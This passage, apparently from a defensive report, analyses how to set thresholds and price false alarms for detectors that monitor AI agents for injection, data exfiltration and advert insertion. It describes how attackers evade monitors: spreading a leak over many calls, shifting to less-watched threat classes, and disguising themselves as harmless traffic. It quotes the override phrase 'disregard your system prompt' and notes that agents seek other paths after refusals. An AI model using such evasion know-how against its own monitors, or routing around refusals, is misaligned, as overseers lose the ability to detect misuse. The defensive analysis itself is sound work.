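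These precision figures imply an FPR of about 1.3% on ordinary benign prompts. Shire and Kim also built a "hard-benign" set of 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, mostly because they are about security or the instructions developers give to models. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600. Their simplest detector gave a 72% probability of being an injection to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

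At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the written ones. If 5% of a company's benign traffic resembled the public prompts, the overall FPR would rise from 1.3% to about 2.8%, and precision at 999:1 would halve to about 3.4%. The 5% is a guess, and Shire and Kim warn that error rates on a stress set like this don't predict error rates in deployment.

Raising the threshold would not fix the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa scored about a third of the hard-benign prompts at least 0.9. None of the three detectors Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%.

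The type of benign traffic matters just as much when a detector reviews whole sessions. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which uses the tools an agent called and simple features of its behaviour, has an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack and the rest matched their mix of benign sessions, it would flag 203 sessions in every 1,000, with 12.2 false alarms for each attack it caught, a precision of 7.6%. Precision would rise to 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and fall to 3.9% if all of them were designed to look suspicious. A team that knows its exact base rate could therefore still misjudge precision by a factor of three.

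Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. At the same 2% rate, its precision ranged from 5% to 32%, depending on the benchmark and the language model it used.

### What 610 flagged sessions can show

Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 internal sessions that its own detector had flagged for dangerous agent activity. Reviewers confirmed 21 as real detections, marked 2 as candidates, set 26 aside for more context and classed 561 as authorised engineering or security work. Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved cases turn out to be real. Snowflake says these figures do not measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions and the review standard was conservative.

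The detector flagged about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed case, but the figures don't establish that the threshold was too low. That ratio is worthwhile if catching a confirmed case averts, on average, a loss of more than 27 times the cost of a false alarm. Snowflake reports neither the loss averted nor the cost of a false alarm. Using the running example's costs, 27 false alarms come to about $135, which is trivial compared with the cost of a leaked secret but far too much to spend on stopping an advert.

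The average also doesn't show how many of the alerts near the threshold were real. If all 21 confirmed cases were among the 100 highest scores, Snowflake could have raised the threshold without missing any of them. If they were spread evenly across the scores, lowering it might have caught more. To tell which, Snowflake would need to measure precision in each band of scores and check a sample of unflagged sessions for cases the detector missed.

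The detector's FPR may still be very low. Snowflake says elsewhere that the system processes about 18,000 agent trajectories (records of an agent's steps) a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. At a flag rate of 0.2%, precision would be 3.4% if misuse occurred in about 1 trajectory in 15,000 and the detector caught all of it. This calculation is only illustrative because Snowflake doesn't say that the 610 sessions came from the same set-up.

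Giving the detector more context can help more than moving the threshold. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's defences, the detector found risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In a control group of engineers with about 12,000 trajectories, it flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. One real case in three flags is much better than 3.4%, but three flags are far too few to estimate precision.

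### When rarity cancels severity

The required slope of the ROC curve, ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN), also measures how strong the evidence must be to flag a call. A slope of 25 means a call is worth flagging only if its features are at least 25 times as likely in a harmful call as in a benign one. The slope is about 1 for exfiltration and 25 for adverts, so the company should flag exfiltration on much weaker evidence.

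If leaks become a hundred times rarer, at 1 call in a million, there is one leak every 100 days. Each leak still costs $50,000 and p* is still 0.0001, but the slope rises to about 100. Flagging exfiltration then takes four times as much evidence as flagging an advert. The table shows the effect on the invented ROC curve.

| Class | Base rate | Required slope | Best FPR | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
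| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 13.4% | 67% |
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.75% | 38% |
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.04% | 21% |
| B | 1 in 100 | 25 | 0.24% | 30% |

At an attack rate of 1 in a million, the company should accept a false-positive rate for exfiltration that is about a sixth of the rate for adverts. If it kept the old 13.4% setting because leaks are severe, false alarms and missed leaks would cost it about $6,850 a day, compared with $500 a day in leaks if it had no detector at all.

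If R is the cost ratio, class A warrants the lower evidence threshold only when

R_A/R_B > [(1 − π_A)/π_A] / [(1 − π_B)/π_B].

When both classes are rare, the right side is close to π_B/π_A, so the cost ratio has to grow by a larger factor than the rarity. The cost ratio for exfiltration is 2,500 times the one for adverts, which is more than enough if exfiltration is about 100 times rarer than adverts but too little if it is about 10,000 times rarer. The two classes need equal evidence when exfiltration occurs in about 1 call in 250,000, or once every 25 days.

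If false alarms cost the same in both classes, the looser setting goes to the class that would cost more in total with no detector, where total cost is the severity of an attack multiplied by its frequency. Exfiltration at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $50,000 a day, compared with $2,000 for adverts, so exfiltration gets the looser setting. At 1 in a million, exfiltration would cost $500 a day, so adverts get the looser setting instead.

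The condition compares strength of evidence. The best FPRs follow the same order only if the detector is equally good at both classes. The condition also applies only to scores that don't yet reflect the base rate. A score of 0.9 from a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign calls justifies a class A flag when leaks occur in 1 call in 10,000. At 1 in a million, the true odds are 9 to 999,999, and the call should pass. If the team has already corrected the scores for the base rate, it should compare them directly with p*, because raising the threshold for rarity would count the rarity twice.

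### Estimating a base rate from few attacks

Axelsson admitted that his base rate was subjective and suggested either measuring attack frequencies or deriving them from a model of how attacks happen. Neither is easy for a class such as exfiltration, where a company may go months without a confirmed case.

Public web data offer a starting point for estimating how common injected text is. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because a phrase search misses attacks with unusual wording. The pages came from only 285 hosts, so a few site owners account for much of the count.

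Even a perfect count of injected pages would not give the base rate of harm. Many of the injections were meant to protect a site's content or identify AI visitors. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on such pages, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials with plain text and in about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure. At 8%, an injection would succeed about once in 1.5 million visits to randomly chosen pages. But agents don't visit pages at random, and an attacker who wants a particular company's secrets will put the injection where that company's agents will read it.

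A company's own records can at least set an upper limit on the base rate of leaks. If a thorough check of N calls finds no leak, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 30 days without a leak, the company in the example could put the rate below 1 in 100,000. It would need about 75 days to rule out rates above 1 in 250,000, the rate at which exfiltration and adverts need equal evidence. A clean record sets no lower limit, and it is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed a leak.

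Estimating the base rate from the number of flags is less reliable. If the detector flags a share q of all calls, the base rate is π = (q − FPR)/(recall − FPR). With a 1% FPR and 40% recall, underestimating the FPR by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.26 percentage points to the estimated base rate, which is about 26 times the true rate for class A.

It is better to look for missed attacks directly. With the same FPR and recall, and leaks in 1 in 10,000 calls, reviewers would have to read about 16,500 randomly chosen unflagged calls to find one missed leak. It makes more sense to sample mostly from calls that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to represent all calls. Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace in its trials, including those the detector had judged benign, and sent disagreements to people. This saves a lot of human reading, but it won't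 find an attack that all three models miss.

The estimate will still be rough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for requested actions whose base rates differ. Costs can be calculated over the same range. On the invented curve, with leaks at 1 in 10,000 calls, setting the class A threshold with a base rate ten times too low adds about 36% to the daily cost. A base rate ten times too high would lead the company to flag every call and would more than double its daily cost. Overestimating the rate by a factor of a hundred can be much worse, as the $6,850 bill for a $500 problem shows.

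*Evaluating Deception* also suggests checking only high-value decision points, which raises the base rate among the items checked. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 daily calls send data outside, and all leaks happen in those calls. A leak rate of 1 in a million calls then becomes 1 in 50,000 among the calls checked, and the required slope falls from 100 to 5, below the 25 for adverts. The slope falls because sending data outside is evidence of a leak, being 20 times as common in leaks as in harmless calls, so the detector has to provide less of the evidence. This helps only if the detector wasn't already using that fact to tell leaks from harmless calls. If it was, its ROC curve for those 500 calls will be worse than the one the team measured on all 10,000.

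## Why should data exfiltration have a different tolerance from low-cost noise?

In the running example, a missed leak costs $50,000 and a missed advert costs $20. The number of false alarms the company should accept for each class depends on these costs and on how rare the class is, since rarity can offset severity. The $20 figure is easy to defend, but the $50,000 figure is harder because leaks vary enormously and published loss figures cover events much larger than a single tool call.

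### What makes a miss expensive

How serious a miss is depends on the size of the damage, how widely it varies, whether anyone can undo it, and how much of it a quick response would prevent. A security hole at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how much these can differ within one incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the site's open database exposed private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses and about 1.5 million bot "passwords". A site can cancel passwords and issue new ones, but it can't recall an email address or a message that someone has copied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that private messages can become raw material for fraud.

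| | Production key | Customer records | Advert in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | Depends on what a thief does with the key | Grows with the number and sensitivity of the records | A moment of the reader's attention |
| Spread of losses | Very wide, from nothing to ruin | Wide | Narrow |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by revoking the key, but earlier misuse remains | No | Yes, by deleting the advert |
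| What a fast response saves | Most of the loss | A little, by warning the customers | Almost nothing, since little is at stake |

The loss from a leaked key depends mostly on how long the key stays valid. Suppose a thief takes a day on average to use a leaked key, with the same chance in every hour, and that using it does $100,000 of damage. If some other control finds the leak and the company revokes the key within an hour, there is a 4% chance that the thief has already used it, so the expected loss is about $4,100. After a week, the expected loss is almost the full $100,000. If each false alarm costs $5, the threshold p* would be about 1 in 800 for a company that revokes keys within an hour and 1 in 20,000 for one that takes a week. Uber is closer to the second case, because its session reviews often found leaked credentials too late.

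Responding after customer records have been stolen does little to reduce the loss, so a gate that stops them before they leave averts nearly all of it. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) estimates that detection and response can cut the cost of an insurance claim by a factor of 1,000. That figure is probably closer to the best case than the typical one. It also covers all kinds of insured losses, including business interruption, which a fast response can reduce more than it can reduce the harm from records already taken.

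The potential loss can also change during a session. An agent can do more harm with a web request after it has opened the customer database than before. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) studies this problem for physical systems, where the damage from an attack depends on the system's current state, and the best threshold can change with that state.

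The cost formula uses the mean loss, which a few very large losses can pull far above the typical loss. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study 2025* (2025) gives a median loss of nearly $3 million for a security incident, with extreme events reaching $32 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution (a common model for quantities with a long upper tail) and $32 million is the 95th percentile, the mean is about $8.4 million. A company that used the median instead would set its threshold almost three times too high.

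Even the mean loss may be too low a figure for a company that one large loss would bankrupt. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and for the same reason such a company might accept more false alarms than it would under the expected-cost rule. This argument applies to exfiltration but not to adverts, because no single advert could bankrupt a company.

### Why an average breach cost doesn't fit one tool call

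The best-known loss figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which puts the global average at $4.99 million. A company would be mistaken to use this as the cost of a missed leak. If it did, and false alarms cost $5 each, the alert threshold would be a leak probability of about 1 in a million. On the invented ROC curve, with leaks in 1 call in 10,000, the company would then minimise its apparent costs by flagging every call.

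IBM's average covers only breaches. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), it is based on interviews tied to 602 breached organisations in 16 countries. It excludes leaks that nobody noticed or that caused no harm. For example, an agent that pastes a key into a public bug report has leaked a secret, but the average doesn't include that leak if a colleague deletes the report and replaces the key.

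A breach also usually exposes far more records than a single tool call, so the average cost of a breach is a poor estimate for one call. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) gives an average of 39,500 compromised records and a cost of 255 million rupees, or roughly 6,500 rupees a record. Multiplying that rate by the number of records in one call could underestimate the cost. IBM attributes the rise in its global average to detection, escalation and lost business, and the cost of an investigation doesn't fall in proportion to the number of records exposed.

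Verizon (2026) derives breach losses from insurance claims, which record actual payments but include only the insurable part of the loss. For open claims, the figures are amounts the insurer has set aside and may later adjust.

The average cost of a breach can still be useful as one factor in an estimate. To estimate the cost of a missed leak, the company multiplies the chance that a leaking call grows into a breach by the cost of a breach of the size that call would cause. If one leak in 100 became an average breach and the rest cost nothing, a missed leak would cost $49,900 on average, almost exactly the figure in the running example. If it were one in 1,000, the cost would be $4,990. Nobody publishes that fraction for agents, so a company has to estimate it from its own incidents. A tenfold error in the fraction moves the threshold as much as a tenfold error in the cost of a breach.

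### When one action could belong to either class

So far the company has compared each class's probability with that class's threshold. But one flag can prevent several kinds of harm, and a call may look slightly suspicious in more than one way.

Write p_k for the probability that a call belongs to threat class k, C_k for the loss that a flag would avert if it does, and p_0 for the probability that the call is harmless. Letting the call pass has an expected cost of p_k × C_k for each class, added together. Flagging it has an expected cost of p_0 × C_FP. The company should therefore flag when

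p_1 × C_1 + p_2 × C_2 + … > p_0 × C_FP.

This rule gives p* when there is one threat class, but with several, the company should sometimes flag a call that falls below every separate threshold. Suppose a call has a 0.006% chance of leaking a secret and a 12% chance of carrying an advert. Both chances are below their thresholds (0.01% and 20%), but the expected loss from allowing the call is $3.00 + $2.40 = $5.40, which is more than the $4.40 expected cost of a false alarm.

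The rule matters most when the most likely explanation isn't the most harmful one. For example, an agent reads a web page and then drafts a reply that includes an image from an outside server, with a long string of characters in the image's address. The image could be an advertising banner, with the string identifying the campaign, or a chart that the user asked for. It could also be a leak, because displaying the image sends the address, including any secret in the string, to the server.

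The detector gives probabilities of 10% for an advert, 0.2% for a leak and 89.8% for a harmless image.

| Explanation | Probability | Cost if the company is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 10% | $20 | $2.00 |
| Leak | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100.00 |
| Harmless | 89.8% | $5 | $4.49 |

Passing the image would cost $102 on average and flagging it $4.49, so the company should flag it. The leak accounts for 98% of the expected harm even though an advert is 50 times more likely. A system that first picked the most likely label and then applied that label's threshold would wrongly pass the image.

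Suppose a second check finds that the string doesn't match any private data the agent has read, even after decoding, and the probability of a leak falls to 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is then about $2.50, and the company should let the image through. The check settles the decision even though it provides almost no evidence about whether the image is an advert. A company with limited time to improve its detector would do well to start with checks like this, which distinguish a leak from less harmful explanations.

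The response has to suit every class in the sum. Removing the image before the reply appears would prevent both harms. A note telling the user that the reply may contain advertising might deal with the advert, but the secret would already have leaked, so C_k for the leak would be close to zero with that response.

### A game between a thief and a monitor

*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models the trade-off for an ordinary computer network. An attacker already inside the network wants to move a fixed amount of data, D, from an internal server to a remote host, either through employees' desktops or through internet-facing servers. The attacker chooses a route and a number of rounds, n, and sends D/n in each round. Normal traffic on each link varies randomly. The defender sets a threshold for each link, in standard deviations (σ) above the average, and traffic above it triggers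 an inspection.

A slow leak adds less traffic per round, so it is less likely to trigger an alert, but it has to go unnoticed for longer. If P is the chance that one round goes unnoticed, the attacker expects to get

(D/n) × (P + P² + … + Pⁿ),

because any alert on the route ends the leak. The defender pays for inspections, including those that false alarms set off when there is no attacker, and for the data lost.

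Caulfield sets the data-loss cost at 100,000 and the inspection cost at 100, with no currency for either, so only their ratio of 1,000 is meaningful. The formula as printed adds the 100,000 to the defender's cost for every unnoticed round, however little data leaves in that round. A leak that goes unnoticed for ten rounds would therefore add a million, not 100,000.

Caulfield compares thresholds from 1.5σ to 3σ, applying the same one to every link. The lowest stops almost all exfiltration, but it triggers so many inspections that they can cost more than the data they save. The highest triggers few inspections but lets much more data out, and the cheapest thresholds lie in between. Since normal traffic in the model follows a bell curve, a harmless link exceeds 1.5σ in about 6.7% of rounds and 3σ in about 0.13%, so the lowest threshold produces about 50 times as many false alarms as the highest.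 Each extra desktop adds links that can trigger false alarms.

This supports tolerating more false alarms for exfiltration, but only up to a point. Even when losing a round of data is 1,000 times as bad as having to do an inspection, the defender shouldn't choose the most sensitive setting, because false alarms occur every day, even on days without an attack.

Caulfield then lets both sides respond to each other. At equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender mixes several combinations of thresholds and the attacker goes through the internet-facing servers about two-thirds of the time. The attacker gets about 1.1 of the 20 units of data on average. When Caulfield gives the attacker more data to steal, the attacker sends it at much the same rate over more rounds, up to 280–350 instead of 40–50. An attacker using an agent could also spread out the theft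 by leaking a few characters per call, which is a reason to review whole sessions as well as single calls.

The model probably makes sensitive settings look better than they are, because in it every alert on the attacker's route stops the leak. Caulfield acknowledges that in practice staff may dismiss an alert as false, which gives the attacker more time. This could happen often when nearly all alarms are false, as they are for exfiltration in the running example.

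### Ordinary uploads look like leaks

Agents often send data out when they push code to a server, upload test results, attach files to tickets or call outside services. A leak uses the same tools, so critics of a loose exfiltration threshold can fairly say that it will mostly interrupt routine work.

The similarity between leaks and benign uploads worsens the detector's ROC curve but doesn't change the cost ratio. Suppose the company's exfiltration detector were weaker, with recall equal to the square root of the FPR. The best setting would then flag 25% of benign calls instead of 13.4%, and catch half of all leaks instead of 67%. The total cost would rise from $23,250 to about $37,500 a day. That is still $12,500 less than the cost of having no detector, but the company would get about 2,500 false alarms a day. If the detector couldn't distinguish leaks from benign uploads at all, no threshold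 would save much money.

The objection is therefore a good reason to look for better evidence before accepting more alarms. The destination of an upload and the sensitivity of its contents are often more informative than the upload itself. In Caulfield's game, the defender does best by setting lower thresholds on the links whose traffic varies least, where a leak stands out and false alarms are rarer. Similarly, if an agent normally pushes code to one company server, a first upload to an unknown address stands out. A hard deny, a rule that a class of action is never approved automatically, needs the same care because a ban on all uploads would stop the agent's normal work.

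The right tolerance also depends on other defences. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, who study a firewall and an intrusion detector together, argue that how one security technology is configured affects how the others should be. If a firewall stopped nine leaks in ten by blocking unknown destinations, 1 call in 100,000 would still leak a secret. On the original curve, the detector's best FPR would fall from 13.4% to 0.75%.

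### "Exfiltration" covers trivial and ruinous events

Sending a test database password outside and sending every customer's medical records outside are both exfiltration, so a single cost estimate for the class, such as $50,000, may be wrong for both.

Suppose nine in ten leaks involve test data and cost $100 each, and the rest involve customer records or production keys and cost $499,100 each. The average is still $50,000. Suppose also that only 1,000 of the company's 10,000 daily calls have access to the valuable data, and the company knows which ones. Its cheapest policy on the invented curve is then to flag all 1,000 and let the other 9,000 pass. That costs about $5,000 a day in false alarms and $90 in leaked test data, compared with $23,250 a day with one threshold for the whole class.

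The saving is so large because an agent can't leak records it has never opened, so access to the data is strong evidence. The saving depends on accurate data labels and on a false alarm costing $5, which may be too low if someone must approve every use of customer records. Even with those limits, the objection is correct and the company should split the class.

Setting different tolerances requires a way to sort events by severity. Lee and colleagues assigned damage points to each category of intrusion. For AI agents, *HARP* (2026), a study of how harm grows in multi-agent systems, includes a prompt that has a language model read an agent's log and rate how harmful the current action is. The lowest score, 0.0, means that neither the request nor the action poses a safety risk and there is no third-party attack.

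Ratings like these help to rank events, but they aren't costs. If a company used a five-point scale and priced each point at $20, its worst leak would be priced at $100 and the threshold would be about 0.05, nearly 500 times too high for a $50,000 leak. Pricing each level at about ten times the level below would better match the real spread of losses. The scale should also measure only how bad an event would be if it were real. If a judge gives a low rating because an attack seems unlikely, the multi-class rule will count the probability twice.

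*The Moltbook Files* (2026) supports screening for rare serious events instead of treating a whole stream of data as dangerous. The researchers collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook and trained a language model on them. The model became less factual and less aligned, but training on the same amount of Reddit text did comparable damage. The researchers conclude that the average risk is similar to that of other unfiltered social media, and they recommend extra screening for leaked credentials.

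### Small events can come before large ones

If an injected advert appears in a reply, its sender learns that the agent follows injected text and could ask for a password next. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and the limits of its safeguards before exploiting it, and calls early detection of this probing critical. The article is on the blog of Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary network attacks.

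The cost estimate can include this risk. If one missed advert in 1,000 leads to a $50,000 leak that a flag would have prevented, the expected cost of a miss rises from $20 to $70, and p* falls from 0.2 to about 0.07. A small chance of escalation can therefore lower the threshold for adverts considerably, but it remains hundreds of times higher than the threshold for leaks. Only leaks that a flag would have prevented belong in the estimate, because blocking one advert may not stop its sender from trying again, and the later leak still has to get past the exfiltration detector.

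The company can often use the warning without interrupting anyone, by logging the minor event and raising its estimate of the probability of a leak later in the session. If signs of probing are 20 times as common in sessions that end in a leak as in other sessions, seeing them raises a later call's chance of leaking a secret from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,500, well above the class A threshold. The threshold for the minor event stays tolerant, and the company becomes stricter only where a large loss is possible.

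### Attackers can move to the class watched least

The calculations so far use a fixed base rate, but attackers can react to thresholds. According to *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), if a defender investigates only alerts about high-value targets, attackers can attack moderate-value targets without bothering to hide.

*Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, models this as a game. The defender sets the detection threshold on each of several computer systems, then an attacker who knows the thresholds chooses which systems to attack. The attacker maximises the damage multiplied by the chance that no detector raises an alarm. The defender minimises that expected damage plus the cost of false alarms.

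They prove that, at the best settings, every system is part of at least one of the attacker's best options. If a system weren't, the defender could raise its threshold and get fewer false alarms without giving the attacker a better option. In an example with three systems, using the best single threshold everywhere led to losses for the defender at least 8% higher than with the thresholds their algorithm found. In a model of a water network with 18 sensors, losses were at least 18% higher. Setting each threshold without considering the other systems also did worse than setting them together. These results assume a simple detector and an attacker who knows it perfectly, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

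The same logic applies to threat classes. Suppose the running example has a third class, tampering with the company's code, which costs $20,000 per miss. The exfiltration detector catches 67% of leaks, so an attempted leak does about $16,500 of damage on average. If the company catches only 10% of tampering, each tampering attempt does an average of $18,000 of damage, and an attacker who wants to do the most damage will switch to tampering. The company has to catch at least 17% of tampering to prevent this. If it then accepted more false alarms to catch 80% of leaks, it would gain little against this attacker unless it also caught half of all tampering.

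Displacement, where attackers switch to a less closely watched threat class, is a good reason to watch other serious classes more closely but a weak reason to treat adverts like leaks. Even with no advert detector, an attacker would have to place about 825 adverts to do as much damage as one attempted leak. Someone who wants to hurt the company therefore has no reason to switch to adverts, and an advertiser has little reason to switch to stealing keys.

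A lower alarm threshold may also deter some attackers, which would prevent losses that the count of attacks caught doesn't include. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that the value a firm gets from intrusion detection depends on the detection and false-alarm rates it chooses.

A more harmful attacker can also pretend to be a less harmful one. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) studies a defender who must decide whether an intruder is a spy or a spammer. The spammer mainly attacks the mail server and doesn't adapt. The spy wants the file server but can attack it less often to avoid notice. The defender counts attacks on the file server and calls the intruder a spy if the count reaches a threshold.

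At equilibrium, the spy copies the spammer's pattern of attacks over part of its range, and the defender chooses at random among several thresholds, including some very high ones. This randomness prevents the spy from staying just below a fixed threshold. For a company's agents, though, the same harmless upload would pass one day and fail the next, which would make the detector harder to test and to explain to staff. Summing the expected harm over all classes is an easier precaution against disguise, because a leak that looks like an advert still counts as a possible leak.

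## What does a false alarm cost, and how is it counted?

So far, every false alarm in the running example has cost $5, regardless of who handles it or how many came before it. Because the threshold depends on the cost ratio, doubling the cost of a false alarm has the same effect as halving the cost of a leak.

### From computing time to lost work

Of the computing costs of screening, only the extra work that a flag triggers, such as a second check by a slower model, belongs in C_FP. The company pays to score all 10,000 calls wherever it sets the threshold, so the scoring cost affects whether to run the detector but not which threshold to choose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the classifier reviewing the coding agent's actions adds a small number of tokens per tool call, and that most subscribers no longer pay for them, which leaves Anthropic to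 cover the cost.

An automatic check usually causes a short delay, but waiting for a person can cause a long one, especially if an agent raises a flag at 6 p.m. and nobody looks at it until morning.

If the agent can retry after a refusal, as it can in Claude Code, a false alarm may delay it by only seconds. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested retries in a system that checks an agent scheduling maintenance for industrial machines. One of the system's checks rejects any decision whose urgency doesn't fit the sensor data. With no attack under way, allowing one retry cut the share of decisions sent to a human planner from 46% to 8%. But it also raised the success rate of attacks on the sensors from 8% to 12%.

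Retries can annoy users too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. This can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action, not just the particular command.

If a false alarm halts the agent or discards a tool result the task needs, the harm is the value of the lost work plus any losses from the delay.

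### A reviewer's minutes

When a person reviews a flag, most of the direct cost is their time. Estimates differ enormously because "reviewing an alarm" covers very different jobs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused an agent's actions. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) timed people, many of them students, as they judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. *SherAgent* (2026) gives times for professional analysts investigating serious security alerts, of which their centre receives hundreds a day. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports average triage times at Adobe over 12 weeks, but for faults in e-commerce services, not attacks.

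The table converts these times to money at $90 an hour, the rate that Arunkumar and colleagues assume for a maintenance planner.

| Source | Job | Time per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Approve an action from a plain prompt | 16 seconds | $0.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approve an action with its full history | 33–39 seconds | $0.83–$0.97 |
| *A Controlled Experiment* | Judge a login alarm | 16–21 seconds | $0.39–$0.54 |
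| *SherAgent* | Investigate a high-severity alert | 10–20 minutes | $15–$30 |
| *Agentic Observability* | Triage an e-commerce alert | 18–33 minutes | $28–$50 |

The running example's $5 pays for three minutes and 20 seconds of an analyst's time. That is plenty for an approval prompt but far too little for an investigation. If each exfiltration alarm took 15 minutes, C_FP would be $22.50, and the 1,340 daily false alarms at the lowest-cost setting found earlier would take 335 hours to read. On the invented ROC curve, the best FPR would fall from 13.4% to about 2%. The detector would then catch 46% of leaks and raise about 200 false alarms a day, which would still take six or seven full-time analysts to read.

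None of these times is a good benchmark. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security work, says that no standard method exists for measuring analysts' effort, and that most industry figures record elapsed time. An alert that waits four hours in a queue and then takes five minutes to close would be recorded as taking about four hours. The model bases its own effort values on practitioners' experience and assumes that 20% of the time goes to triage, 50% to analysis and 30% to documentation.

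Reviews can also be wrong. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's alerts, to judge real alarms from their own workplace. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason. If one review in six is wrong, reviewers will log some real attacks as false alarms.

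### Putting a price on each escalation

Papers on agent security rarely count the cost of sending a decision to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues include it, and argue that leaving it out makes every defence that relies on human help look better than it is. They assumed costs of $45 per escalation (30 minutes at $90 an hour), $200 for needless maintenance and $50,000 for a missed failure, and measured only how often each outcome occurred. They assigned no cost to inspections, which, as they point out, favours an agent that always orders one.

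With no attack under way, the full system cost $6.90 per decision. Escalating 8% of decisions accounted for $3.60 of this, and needless maintenance for the rest. The escalation cost is proportional to the assumed price of each escalation, so a company that could settle each case in ten minutes would pay $1.20 per decision instead of $3.60.

An attacker can also raise the cost of false alarms on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor readings to trigger as many escalations as possible, and the system sent 96% of decisions to a person, at an average cost of about $43 per decision. It made no wrong decision on its own in that test, but it did almost no useful work. The calculation uses $45 for every review, which assumes that a planner who had to review nearly everything would be as careful with the last case as with the first.

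### What to count as a false alarm

The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is one analyst's estimate, although the paper is often cited for it. The study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, recruiting them through contacts rather than by random sampling. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one respondent saying 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200.

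In the interviews, most of these "false positives" were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One SOC had a customer that sold a folding "drop table", a phrase that is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC couldn't turn the rule off because real attacks use the same words.

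A benign trigger takes up an analyst's time just as a detector error does, so it belongs in C_FP. But it needs a different remedy, because raising the threshold won't help if the sale looks exactly like an attack. Giving the detector information about what the customer sells might help. Snowflake's 561 flagged but authorised sessions seem to be mostly benign triggers.

User approvals are a poor way to count false alarms. When users repeatedly approve flagged actions, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, their approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A team that counts every approval as a false alarm could raise its threshold too far and miss more attacks.

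The most useful unit also depends on whom the false alarm affects. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports an "Investigation Load", the share of all alerts that reach an analyst. It includes correct flags because an analyst has to read those too. This measure suits a team with a fixed number of staff, but a user whose agent has stopped cares more about how many tasks fail.

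### One percent of calls, 40% of tasks

An FPR that sounds low for a single call can disrupt a large share of tasks. Suppose a detector flags a fraction f of benign outputs, and a task has n of them. Each output passes with probability 1 − f. If the flags are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so the share of tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| FPR per call | Tasks of 10 calls | Tasks of 50 calls | Tasks of 200 calls |
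|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.24% (best for adverts) | 2.4% | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 13.4% (best for exfiltration) | 76.3% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Suppose the company's 10,000 daily calls come from 200 tasks of 50 calls each. At a 1% FPR, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day, which cost $500 if the agent can retry. If the first flag ends the task instead, about 79 tasks fail each day. At $50 per failed task, the same detector at the same threshold costs nearly $4,000 a day.

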